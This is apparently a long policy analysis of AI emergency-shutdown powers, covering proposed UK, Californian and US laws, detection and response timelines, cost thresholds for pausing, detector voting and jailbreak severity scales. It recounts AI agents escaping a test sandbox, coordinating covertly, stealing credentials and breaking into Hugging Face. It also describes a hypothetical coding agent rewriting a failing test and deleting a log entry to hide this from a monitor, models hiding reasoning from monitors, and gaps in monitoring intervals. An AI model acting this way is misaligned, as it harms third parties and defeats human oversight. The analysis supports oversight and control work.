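### Other attempts at the same power

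Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, with the support of 11 MPs. It would let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could resume only once they had taken measures against the danger and begun monitoring for incidents. Operators would get as much notice as possible and could go to the High Court.

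The advantage of aiming the power at data centres is that their operators can stop whatever is running inside, including models run from stolen or downloaded weights. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, the campaign group behind the amendment, argues that the power would help if attackers were using British data centres. But a data centre may also hold a hospital's records, so operators would need equipment that can pick out one customer's machines. The power also could not stop a model that British users reach on servers in Virginia.

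The government did not endorse the amendment. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The objection in the headline is that Britain would still be vulnerable to superintelligence built in the United States. That is true, but it is a poor reason for a country to give up control of the machines it does have.

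California's plan has the best trigger so far. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill requiring kill switches about two years earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), but in September 2026 he told a panel of experts to study the idea. The resulting recommendations, published on November 18 in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could use this power when companies refuse to contain a system, and that large developers would have to demonstrate that their shutdown works.

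To issue an order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This standard covers the pathogen jailbreak before anyone dies, but it probably would not have covered Fable 5 on the evidence that later emerged. Officials would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards. This is only advice so far, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on December 7.

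The Kill Switch Act's main rival in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was introduced on the same day. The bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is mostly about safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on it, lists an emergency authority among the bill's main parts. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is "present or impending", which is a much better basis for an emergency measure than an incident that has already happened. But the bar is high, because a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

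Several of its definitions avoid the Kill Switch Act's problems. It measures a developer's revenue across the whole company, so a new model is covered from the start. Its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, with no exception for tests, and it covers models in use as well as models on offer, so OpenAI could hardly have claimed that the Hugging Face attack was excluded. The list also includes theft of a model's weights by outsiders, while the Kill Switch Act mentions only a model that obtains its own weights.

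The FRONTIER Act is less clear about jailbreaks. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. One clause of the bill disregards information only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model, so pointing to GPT-5.5 would not have helped Anthropic under that clause. But another clause counts help with a cyberweapon only if the help is not publicly available, and a chatbot open to everyone seems fairly public. This should be settled before an official has to apply the law at short notice.

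The newest federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline of the bill on November 19. Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. Until they publish it, nobody can check how it would apply to a real case, as they can with the Kill Switch Act.

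| Proposal | Danger that it addresses | What companies would have to do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident that has occurred | Keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut down | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| UK amendment | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | Install shutdown equipment in data centres, hold exercises, fix the cause before resuming | No government support |
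| California recommendations | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of loss of control | Have shutdown protocols verified and demonstrate that they work | Not yet a bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Write safety frameworks and report incidents | Outline only |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk, including impending risk | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, undergo audits | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is rewriting it |

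### Why not leave it to the companies?

Supporters of a new power broadly argue that developers may fail to act when they should, and that the laws now allowing officials to overrule them were written for other purposes. They add that a shutdown switch is useless unless someone has built it before the emergency. They also argue that governments will try to stop dangerous models anyway, and that it is better for them to do so under a statute that limits their powers.

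Events in 2026 support the worry about developers, and the federal government has done little to address it. In September the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, which does this kind of auditing, as saying that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

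Thierer accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but he objects to a government mandate. He argues that such rules create a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. This does happen in regulated industries, but it does harm only if companies would otherwise have gone further, and the big developers have recently been weakening their promises. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, seems to think that goodwill is not enough. He says in The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) that most laboratories have ways to shut down their systems, but that lawmakers would need to make them mandatory.

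The same article quotes Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher whose view fits the case for emergency powers less easily. He blames the Hugging Face attack on a sandbox that was "very badly engineered" and would have regulators make companies disclose how they build and test their models. He may well be right about the sandbox, but poor engineering can justify emergency powers as well as better engineering, just as the usual response to badly built boilers is to require both better boilers and safety valves.

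Thierer also worries about China, because American law does not bind Chinese developers. He compares the bill with the years of approvals that he blames for the loss of the American commercial drone industry. The comparison doesn't fit very well, because drone makers had to wait for permission to fly, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires no permission to release a model. Keeping a switch in working order is much less of a burden than waiting for a licence. His point has more force against proposals that require audits before release. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, claims the opposite, that developers who can reliably stop their systems will release products faster, but nobody has shown that either.

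### A switch that works on the day

ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* made the practical case early. It argued that factory equipment has an emergency button, but an engineer who notices something alarming in another company's model might need hours or days to find the right person and persuade them to act. ControlAI therefore suggested a fire drill in which all advanced AI services would shut down for five minutes every six months.

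The Indian Express reports that most experts consider such a switch impractical, because AI systems run in many data centres with backups designed to keep them going, and because power grids and financial systems are so closely interconnected. For hosted models, the June shutdown largely answers the objection about data centres and backups, since the companies managed it without a special switch, but it does not answer that objection for copies held by other people.

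Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scene in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out its operators. A shutdown switch should not depend on passwords the model can change, and a company should discover such a flaw in an exercise, before an emergency. Similarly, turning the model off for five minutes on a quiet morning would show which hospitals have no fallback, while service could still be restored within minutes.

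The need for preparation is the best reason for a new statute, because even a lawful order cannot make a company use a control it never built. The Kill Switch Act is weakest on preparation, since it requires a shutdown capability but no drills or demonstration. The Secretary's standards for shutting models down would be voluntary and due three months after the binding rules. The British amendment and the Californian plan are both better on preparation. The Act's sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut models down, and most of those voters probably assumed that someone would test it.

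### Can a statute confine the power?

According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's view of the June order is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for when to use it. If so, a statute that defines when the government may act and requires its orders to be proportionate should leave companies safer from arbitrary orders than they are today. This is supporters' best reply to people who fear the powers would be abused.

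Those people have good grounds for their fear. Thierer calls a mandated switch over a communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and thinks officials are more likely to misuse it than to stop an attack with it. Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an internet emergency switch, which failed partly because it might have threatened free speech and created a single point of failure. A single point of failure is less of a danger here, since under the Act each company would keep its own controls. But the threat to free speech is no smaller, because a government would find it attractive to be able to turn off a chatbot that answers political questions.

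Klaassen and Frazier complain that who can order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified all remain "dangerously unclear". This is a bit unfair to the Kill Switch Act on the first point, since the Act names the Secretary. But they have a strong case about when a shutdown is justified. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The agent rewrites the test so that the program passes, then deletes the log entry that would have revealed this to the monitoring system. Because the agent has concealed an action from a monitor, this counts as a covered incident under the Act. Large developers probably see something like this every week. A Secretary who disliked a particular company could therefore find grounds for a shutdown whenever they wanted, limited only by the requirement of proportion and, later, by the courts.

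The Act's definition therefore covers minor misbehaviour but misses some dangerous misuse because, apart from the clause on deaths and damage, it depends on the kind of thing the model did rather than how much harm might follow. California's formula instead requires an imminent catastrophic threat. This leaves more to judgement, but it would exclude the coding agent and include the pathogen.

Even a perfect definition would limit only the new power. As long as the export-control letter remains available under its vaguer standard, a Secretary of Homeland Security who cannot meet the Act's test can ask the Secretary of Commerce to issue one instead. To limit emergency shutdowns, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only one for dangers of this kind, or attach the same conditions to the old ones.

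### Prospects in Congress

On November 26 the Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. He has pressed for this since August, arguing that models are already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own Senate bill to require a shutdown mechanism, but senators in both parties expected none of the AI bills to move (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

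The FRONTIER Act faces a different problem, a disagreement between Trahan and Obernolte over how far it should override state law. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan now wants it to override only weaker state laws, which would leave room for California's. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

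In January the Democrats take over both chambers, and Lieu joins the leadership that sets the House's agenda. That should get an emergency power a hearing, but President Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry and could veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain for much the same reason. If the present bill lapses on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then take the trigger from California, the drills from Britain and the treatment of tests from the FRONTIER Act.

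## How fast a pause must be

An emergency power prevents harm only if someone can use it in time. Between the first dangerous act and the moment the model stops, someone has to notice the trouble, find out what it is, decide to stop the model and then stop it. A pause prevents serious harm if

*time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to carry out < time to serious harm*

The clock starts when the dangerous behaviour starts, whether or not anyone is watching.

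Detection ends when an alarm reaches a person or program that can respond. The developer controls most of this interval because it runs the monitoring, although a victim or a cloud host may notice first. Confirming that the alarm is real and identifying the model behind it depend on records that usually only the developer has. The time to decide depends on who has the authority, for example a duty engineer, a chief executive or a cabinet secretary. Engineers at the developer or the cloud host then carry out the decision. In June they withdrew Fable 5 less than five hours after the government's letter.

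The time to serious harm depends on what the model or its user is trying to do, so nobody fully controls it. A developer can lengthen it by capping how much an agent may do in an hour, or by holding payments and messages until someone has checked them. For some harms the time is practically zero. Once a model has shown a user workable instructions for making a pathogen, stopping the model will not take them back, so the developer has to block the answer before the user sees it.

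The four steps need not come in that order. Because a pause is reversible, staff can stop a model first and confirm the danger afterwards. This removes the confirmation time from the total delay, but staff will sometimes stop a model when there was no danger.

### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

The attack on Hugging Face is the best case for testing the condition, because OpenAI's technical report gives the times of many of the events to the minute, in UTC.

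| Date in 2026 | What the agents had done | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed, and left messages for one another | An internal team noticed both |
| June 27 | Probed the research network | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Taken over a shared internal service, which had crashed | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on July 7 |
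| July 8 | Regained access to the internet | No recorded response |
| July 10 to 13 | Found login details for Hugging Face, then broke in | No recorded response |
| July 17 | | The day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Started taking over a research cluster | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
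| July 20 | | Staff connected the agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |

The agents got back onto the internet at 00:06 on July 8 and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11. OpenAI therefore had about 76 hours to prevent the extraction. The alert that led to the stop came 276 hours after the July 8 escape, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Detection took 98% of the time between the escape and the first stop. Even an instant response to the alert would have been more than eight days late.

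Measuring from July 8 makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was, because people there had seen warning signs well before then. The internal team noticed the unauthorised internet access about 46 days before the break-in. On June 27 the on-call staff understood that agents were using the shared service as a message board. But the leaders who handled the July 5 takeover did not know how significant those messages were, and they responded by repairing the service and letting the tests resume. The alarms worked in May and June, but staff lost time working out what they meant. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

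The hours after the July 19 alert also mattered, though more for OpenAI than for Hugging Face. While staff investigated, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own store and gained control of machines in its research cluster. OpenAI also took longer to carry out the stop than the first orders suggest. It ended all training and inference of the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down another version from the same family that staff had missed.

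### What a faster legal order could have changed

If the AI Kill Switch Act had been in force in July, even a Secretary of Homeland Security who could sign an order within a minute of learning the facts would have been too late to stop the break-in. The Secretary would not have known about the attack until Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. Even then, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI found out on July 20. By then the break-in had been over for a week, and OpenAI's staff were already stopping the tests.

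The attack was also quick. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. Even an official who learned of the break-in as it began would have had to identify the developer, get the evidence and issue the order that same day, a Saturday.

An outside official could have intervened between July 5 and July 7 and kept the agents from getting back online on July 8, if OpenAI had been required to report the takeover of its internal service immediately and the official had been able to forbid the tests from resuming. But it seems optimistic to expect an official to see in two days a danger that OpenAI's own incident leaders missed with far better access to the records.

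Rules that apply before an incident, and don't require an official to act during the emergency, would have helped more. A duty to monitor internal tests as closely as public products could have sped up detection. A duty to report every unexplained escape to one person with authority to stop the tests could have brought together what the separate teams knew.

Hugging Face also had delays. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its investigators used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the days they would have expected. They first tried models hosted by other companies, but the models' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched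 to GLM-5.2, an openly released model that it could run itself. Safeguards meant to slow attackers therefore also lengthened the time to confirm an attack. Developers could avoid this by approving known security teams in advance.

### From an internal test to a public service

This happened in an internal evaluation with safeguards deliberately switched off, so the timings do not apply directly to a model that customers use. OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task. It also found that the reviewing software it offers to customers would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI designed these tests itself after it knew what had gone wrong, but a reduction that large probably means the same agents would have done less damage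 in a public product.

The last step should also be quicker. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its public service runs on a more centralised system than its research does.

Deciding will probably take longer. The June 27 alert concerned a test that no customer depended on, and the staff still let the test run. Someone deciding whether to interrupt a service with hundreds of millions of users will want much better evidence and will probably want to phone a superior first.

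Problems could be detected faster or slower in a public model than in an internal test. Many outsiders watch a public model, and some of them will complain loudly. But a duty engineer can't look up what a customer intends, as they can the purpose of an internal test. An agent scanning a network, for example, may belong to a security firm hired by the network's owner. Monitoring also covers less of the public service. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in late October, OpenAI's expanded system covered every training run and evaluation of its most capable models, but only selected external deployments.

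People inside the company had the relevant facts weeks in advance but did not put them together. This finding is the most likely to carry over from tests to a public service, which has more teams and so more points where a warning may not be passed on.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI responded by limiting how long its staff may spend confirming an alert. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

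When the rule was announced, its monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities, the monitoring covered any use with tools. The rule therefore governs OpenAI's research and does not commit the company to pausing ChatGPT within an hour.

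The rule would probably have changed the outcome on June 27. The on-call staff decided that the agents' behaviour wasn't bad enough to justify stopping the test. Under the new rule, they would have had to ask whether the alarm was false. They had already established that it was real, so they would have had to pause if the alert counted as severe enough to trigger the rule.

An hour is also a little optimistic as a description of the total delay, because the first 30 minutes start only when the monitoring picks something up. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that for the most advanced training runs, an AI reviewer checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its notes to free up memory. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If an agent misbehaves just after a check and every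 later step uses its full allowance, the delay comes to about 90 minutes, plus up to 35 seconds for Control Room, OpenAI's system for cutting off research jobs. (NDTV reports that the company wants to reduce those 35 seconds to zero, which is welcome but hardly the bottleneck.)

Ninety minutes would have been ample in July. It would have been useless at Knight Capital, which lost its $460 million in about 45.

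OpenAI has tested the monitoring by replaying the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was apparently the second escape, on the night of July 9, since the first came 76 hours before the breach. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this sort of behaviour while investigating the incident. The next incident may look different.

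The September 20 escape was a harder test because nobody expected it. The alert came within 15 minutes, so under the August rule staff should have stopped the run within roughly 45 minutes of the escape. Because the automatic stop failed, they took about two and a half hours. OpenAI's technical report describes work on software that would end an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond, and the company eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

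OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use for inference, although this varies a lot between jobs. Detectors that read the model's internal activity need little computing power and can screen traffic first, so that most of it never goes to the AI reviewer. OpenAI skips this step for its most advanced training runs and sends everything to the reviewer. Doing the same for every conversation on a public service would be a heavy expense for a company competing on price. A developer is more likely to reserve full review for agents that can do damage quickly, which seems a sensible place to start.

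### Automatic halts in the stock market

Stock exchanges have long used automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers. In the United States, all share trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Because the exchanges set these thresholds in advance, deciding to halt takes almost no time.

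In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market fell by 7% on four days. Each fall triggered a 15-minute trading halt, and none reached 13% after trading resumed. An industry working group that reviewed the four halts concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm.

China's experience was much worse. On January 4, 2016, it began halting trading for 15 minutes when share prices fell 5% and closing the market for the day when they fell 7%. Prices hit both limits that afternoon. On January 7, they fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, then reached 7% a couple of minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

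Many economists suspected a "magnet effect", in which investors who see a halt approaching sell quickly for fear of being unable to sell later. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in a mathematical model of a market. In the model, the circuit breaker makes prices more volatile, and it raises the chance of reaching the limit by more as the price gets closer to it. Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the rule. The spacing of the limits probably mattered in China, where a further fall of two percentage points after the first halt would end trading for the day, compared with thirteen points in the United States in 2020.

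A similar rush could happen with a deployed model if its developer announces that it will slow the model down at the first serious alarm and suspend it at the second. Someone with a working jailbreak would have a strong reason to use it as much as possible after the first alarm. The developer can prevent most of this rush by making the first restriction a strict cap on use and by not announcing how close the suspension is. An exchange cannot hide how close a trading halt is, because every trader can see the index.

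The comparison fails in more important ways. Everyone agrees on the level of the S&P 500, but no single number measures how dangerous a model has become, so an automatic stop for AI can be only as good as the monitor that triggers it. Fifteen minutes may be enough for frightened investors to reconsider and for buyers to appear, but a flawed model will still be flawed when the time is up. A pause caused by a dangerous fault therefore should not end automatically, as a trading halt safely can.

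Unlike falling share prices, a model might also learn to avoid the trigger. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and training that punishes suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide it. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, was aware of this risk and had designed the training to minimise it.

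The value of deciding in advance does carry over. It works best for narrow stops that are easy to reverse, such as ending one agent's job or withdrawing one tool, where a false alarm delays a customer by an hour. Automatically suspending a whole public model would be much harder to justify, and whether it is justified depends heavily on how often the alarm is likely to be false.

### Who can act in time

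How quickly a model could cause serious harm determines who can usefully hold the power to stop it. No cabinet secretary can act within minutes, however well Congress drafts the statute. An official can decide in advance what software and duty staff must do in those minutes. When the danger develops over a day or more, an official can also overrule a developer.

| Time to serious harm | Who can act in time | What they can do |
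|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Software only | Block an answer, enforce a cap, hold back an agent's action or end its job |
| Minutes | Duty staff at the developer or cloud host, if they already have permission | End jobs, close accounts, withdraw a tool or move users to a fallback model that is already running |
| Hours | The developer's executives, or an official who already has evidence and a legal power | Suspend the whole model, or order the developer to do so |
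| Days | Officials who first learn of the danger from an incident report, and data-protection authorities | Investigate, warn other possible victims and order restrictions |
| Weeks | The European Commission under its normal procedure, and courts | Hear the developer, then restrict or withdraw the model for longer |

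## How much evidence a pause should require

Anyone who has to stop a model within minutes will have incomplete evidence. How much evidence they need depends mainly on how much harm the pause would cause and how much it would prevent.

Suppose a pause costs C, in lost work and income, whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, the pause averts harm H. Let p be the probability that it is real. On average, pausing averts p × H and costs C, so it is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C. Dividing by H gives a simple rule:

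*pause if p > C/H*

In an invented case, a developer suspects that agents running on its model have begun breaking into other companies' networks.

| Response | Cost | Harm averted if the danger is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one suspicious agent's job | $500 | $1 million | 0.05% |
| Withdraw web access from all agents for a day | $2 million | $80 million | 2.5% |
| Suspend the model worldwide for a day | $48 million | $100 million | 48% |

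Ending one job is worthwhile if the chance of danger is at least one in 2,000. Suspending the whole model worldwide requires a chance of nearly 50%, and even that threshold is too low if the developer has already withdrawn web access. The suspension then costs another $46 million and averts only another $20 million of harm, so it would be a mistake even if the danger were certain. But if withdrawing web access would avert only $10 million of harm, the suspension would avert a further $90 million and be worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 51%.

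Being able to reverse a pause quickly limits the cost of a false alarm. If staff can recognise the mistake and restore the model within an hour, it costs $2 million instead of $48 million. But a pause that staff could reverse in an hour may still last much longer, as Fable 5's did in June.

Developers already apply something like this rule to single requests. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from penetration testing, in which companies hire people to attack their own systems, until the company can better limit such work to known good actors. Most people who ask for help with it are presumably professionals, but blocking them is still defensible because a weaker model can take over with little loss and the rare criminal could do a lot of damage.

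### What the rule leaves out

H is usually the least certain number. Suppose staff think a real attack has a 90% chance of doing $10 million of damage, a 9% chance of doing $100 million and a 1% chance of doing $10 billion. The average is $118 million, and $100 million of that comes from the 1% case. Using the average is correct, but the decision then depends almost entirely on a figure nobody can check. Someone who imagines a large enough catastrophe could justify any pause on almost no evidence, so people who propose a pause should have to give reasons for their estimate of H as well as p. For example, they could show which systems the agent can reach.

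The rule also considers only two options, pausing now or never, but staff can investigate before deciding. Investigating improves their estimate of p, but if an intruder is copying files in the meantime, a later pause prevents less harm, and may prevent little by the time staff are certain.

False alarms also erode trust. After several, customers find ways around the restrictions and staff start dismissing alerts. If T is the value of the trust lost to each false alarm, the threshold rises to (C + T)/(H + T). In the example, a T of $10 million raises the threshold for withdrawing web access from 2.5% to about 13%.

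Finally, whoever decides may not bear all the consequences. A developer that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm, but counts the whole cost of the pause, will wait until the probability reaches 25%, instead of 2.5%, before it cuts web access. An official may pause too readily, because someone else loses the income and the public will blame the official for a catastrophe.

### Why most alerts are false

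A very accurate detector can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 sessions in a day, and ten of them are dangerous. A detector catches 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about ten dangerous sessions and 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

That 1% is enough to justify ending the agent's job in the example, or holding its next payment until someone reviews it. Permanently closing the customer's account would be much harder to defend, because about 99 of every 100 customers who lost their accounts would be innocent. Suspending the whole model at each alert would mean stopping it about 1,000 times a day.

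At this scale, people could check all these alerts. At ten minutes each, 1,010 alerts take about 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A service with a hundred million sessions a day would need about 2,100 people. Running a second detector on the flagged sessions first would be cheaper. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, it leaves about 11 alerts, roughly 91% of them real, which one person can check in a morning.

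Even then, the evidence concerns 11 sessions. To suspend the whole model, staff need evidence about the whole model, such as a sudden change in the number of alerts. If false alarms occur independently, the daily count from a detector that averages 1,000 a day will rarely differ from that average by more than about 100. A jump to 1,300 the day after someone posts a jailbreak online would be strong evidence that something had changed, although the cause might be harmless, such as a university course setting its students a hacking exercise.

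The detector in the example is better than some real ones. The Decoder's *Claude Jailbreak results are in, and the hackers won* (2025) reports that an early Anthropic classifier system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests and wrongly flagged an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. At those rates, with ten dangerous sessions in a million, about one alert in 400 would be real. Newer classifiers are probably more accurate, but tests also overstate a detector's accuracy because attackers adapt. In a public challenge that followed, four people passed every level within days, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

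### Voting among detectors

Chemical plants face a similar problem. A single faulty pressure sensor could shut down production for nothing or miss a real rise in pressure. Many plants therefore fit three sensors and shut down when at least two read too high.

Suppose three detectors each have a 1% chance of raising a false alarm when there is no danger and a 1% chance of missing a real danger, and their errors are independent. Two-out-of-three voting fails only when at least two detectors are wrong at once. The probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 for exactly two errors plus 0.01³ for three, or about 0.03%.

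| When to stop | False stops | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, used alone, raises an alarm | 1% | 1% |
| Any of three detectors raises an alarm | 3% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three raise an alarm | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three raise an alarm | 0.0001% | 3% |

The best number of alarms to require depends on C/H. One alarm out of three might be enough to hold back a payment, while a worldwide suspension might need all three. Even with voting, false alarms can outnumber real ones when dangers are rare. Among a million sessions, a false-stop rate of 0.03% produces about 300 false alarms alongside the ten real ones.

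These figures also depend heavily on the detectors failing independently. If the developer trained all three on the same examples, a jailbreak that gets past one will probably get past the others. If all three read the same log, they will all miss any action that isn't in it. Suppose only a tenth of each detector's errors are shared, so that all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Two-out-of-three voting then fails about 0.12% of the time, four times the rate given by the simple calculation. An attacker who can keep trying makes this worse by searching for whatever gets past two detectors at once.

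Detectors that monitor different things are more likely to make different mistakes. A developer could combine a classifier that analyzes the conversation with a network sensor that records where an agent connects. A third detector might monitor the model's internal signals. OpenAI is developing activation classifiers that do this, according to Kumari's *Explained*. Reports from different people can also share a single source. At least six companies called US officials about Fable 5 in June, but if the others were repeating what Amazon had found, the officials had only one piece of evidence.

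### Grading a jailbreak

People can often agree that a jailbreak works and still disagree about how much harm it allows. The existence of a jailbreak can't be enough to trigger a pause, because every model has them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. In June, Anthropic objected that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt all new deployments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*.

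When it brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic proposed to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- **Breadth:** how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique

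Capability gain and breadth mostly affect H. The other two mostly affect the probability that someone will cause the harm, and how soon.

A draft scale for rating jailbreaks followed within days. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, the four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack would be a CJS-4. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0.

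That gain is relative to the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero.

The Frontier Model Forum published a later version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, in November. It scores four similar components from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

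Suppose someone discovers that a model will write working attacks on one manufacturer's office routers if the user pretends to be marking an exam. Other public models can find some of the routers' flaws but rarely produce a working attack. The trick takes an experienced user several attempts, and someone posted it on a forum yesterday.

| Component | Zero means | Three means | Router jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
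| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 2 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 3 |

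The total is 7 out of 12, though another reviewer could reasonably change the middle scores by a point. If the discoverer had reported the jailbreak privately, ease of discovery might have scored 1, making the total 5. If a free model can write the same attacks next month, the capability gain score falls to zero and the jailbreak counts as trivial on this scale, even though the routers are no safer.

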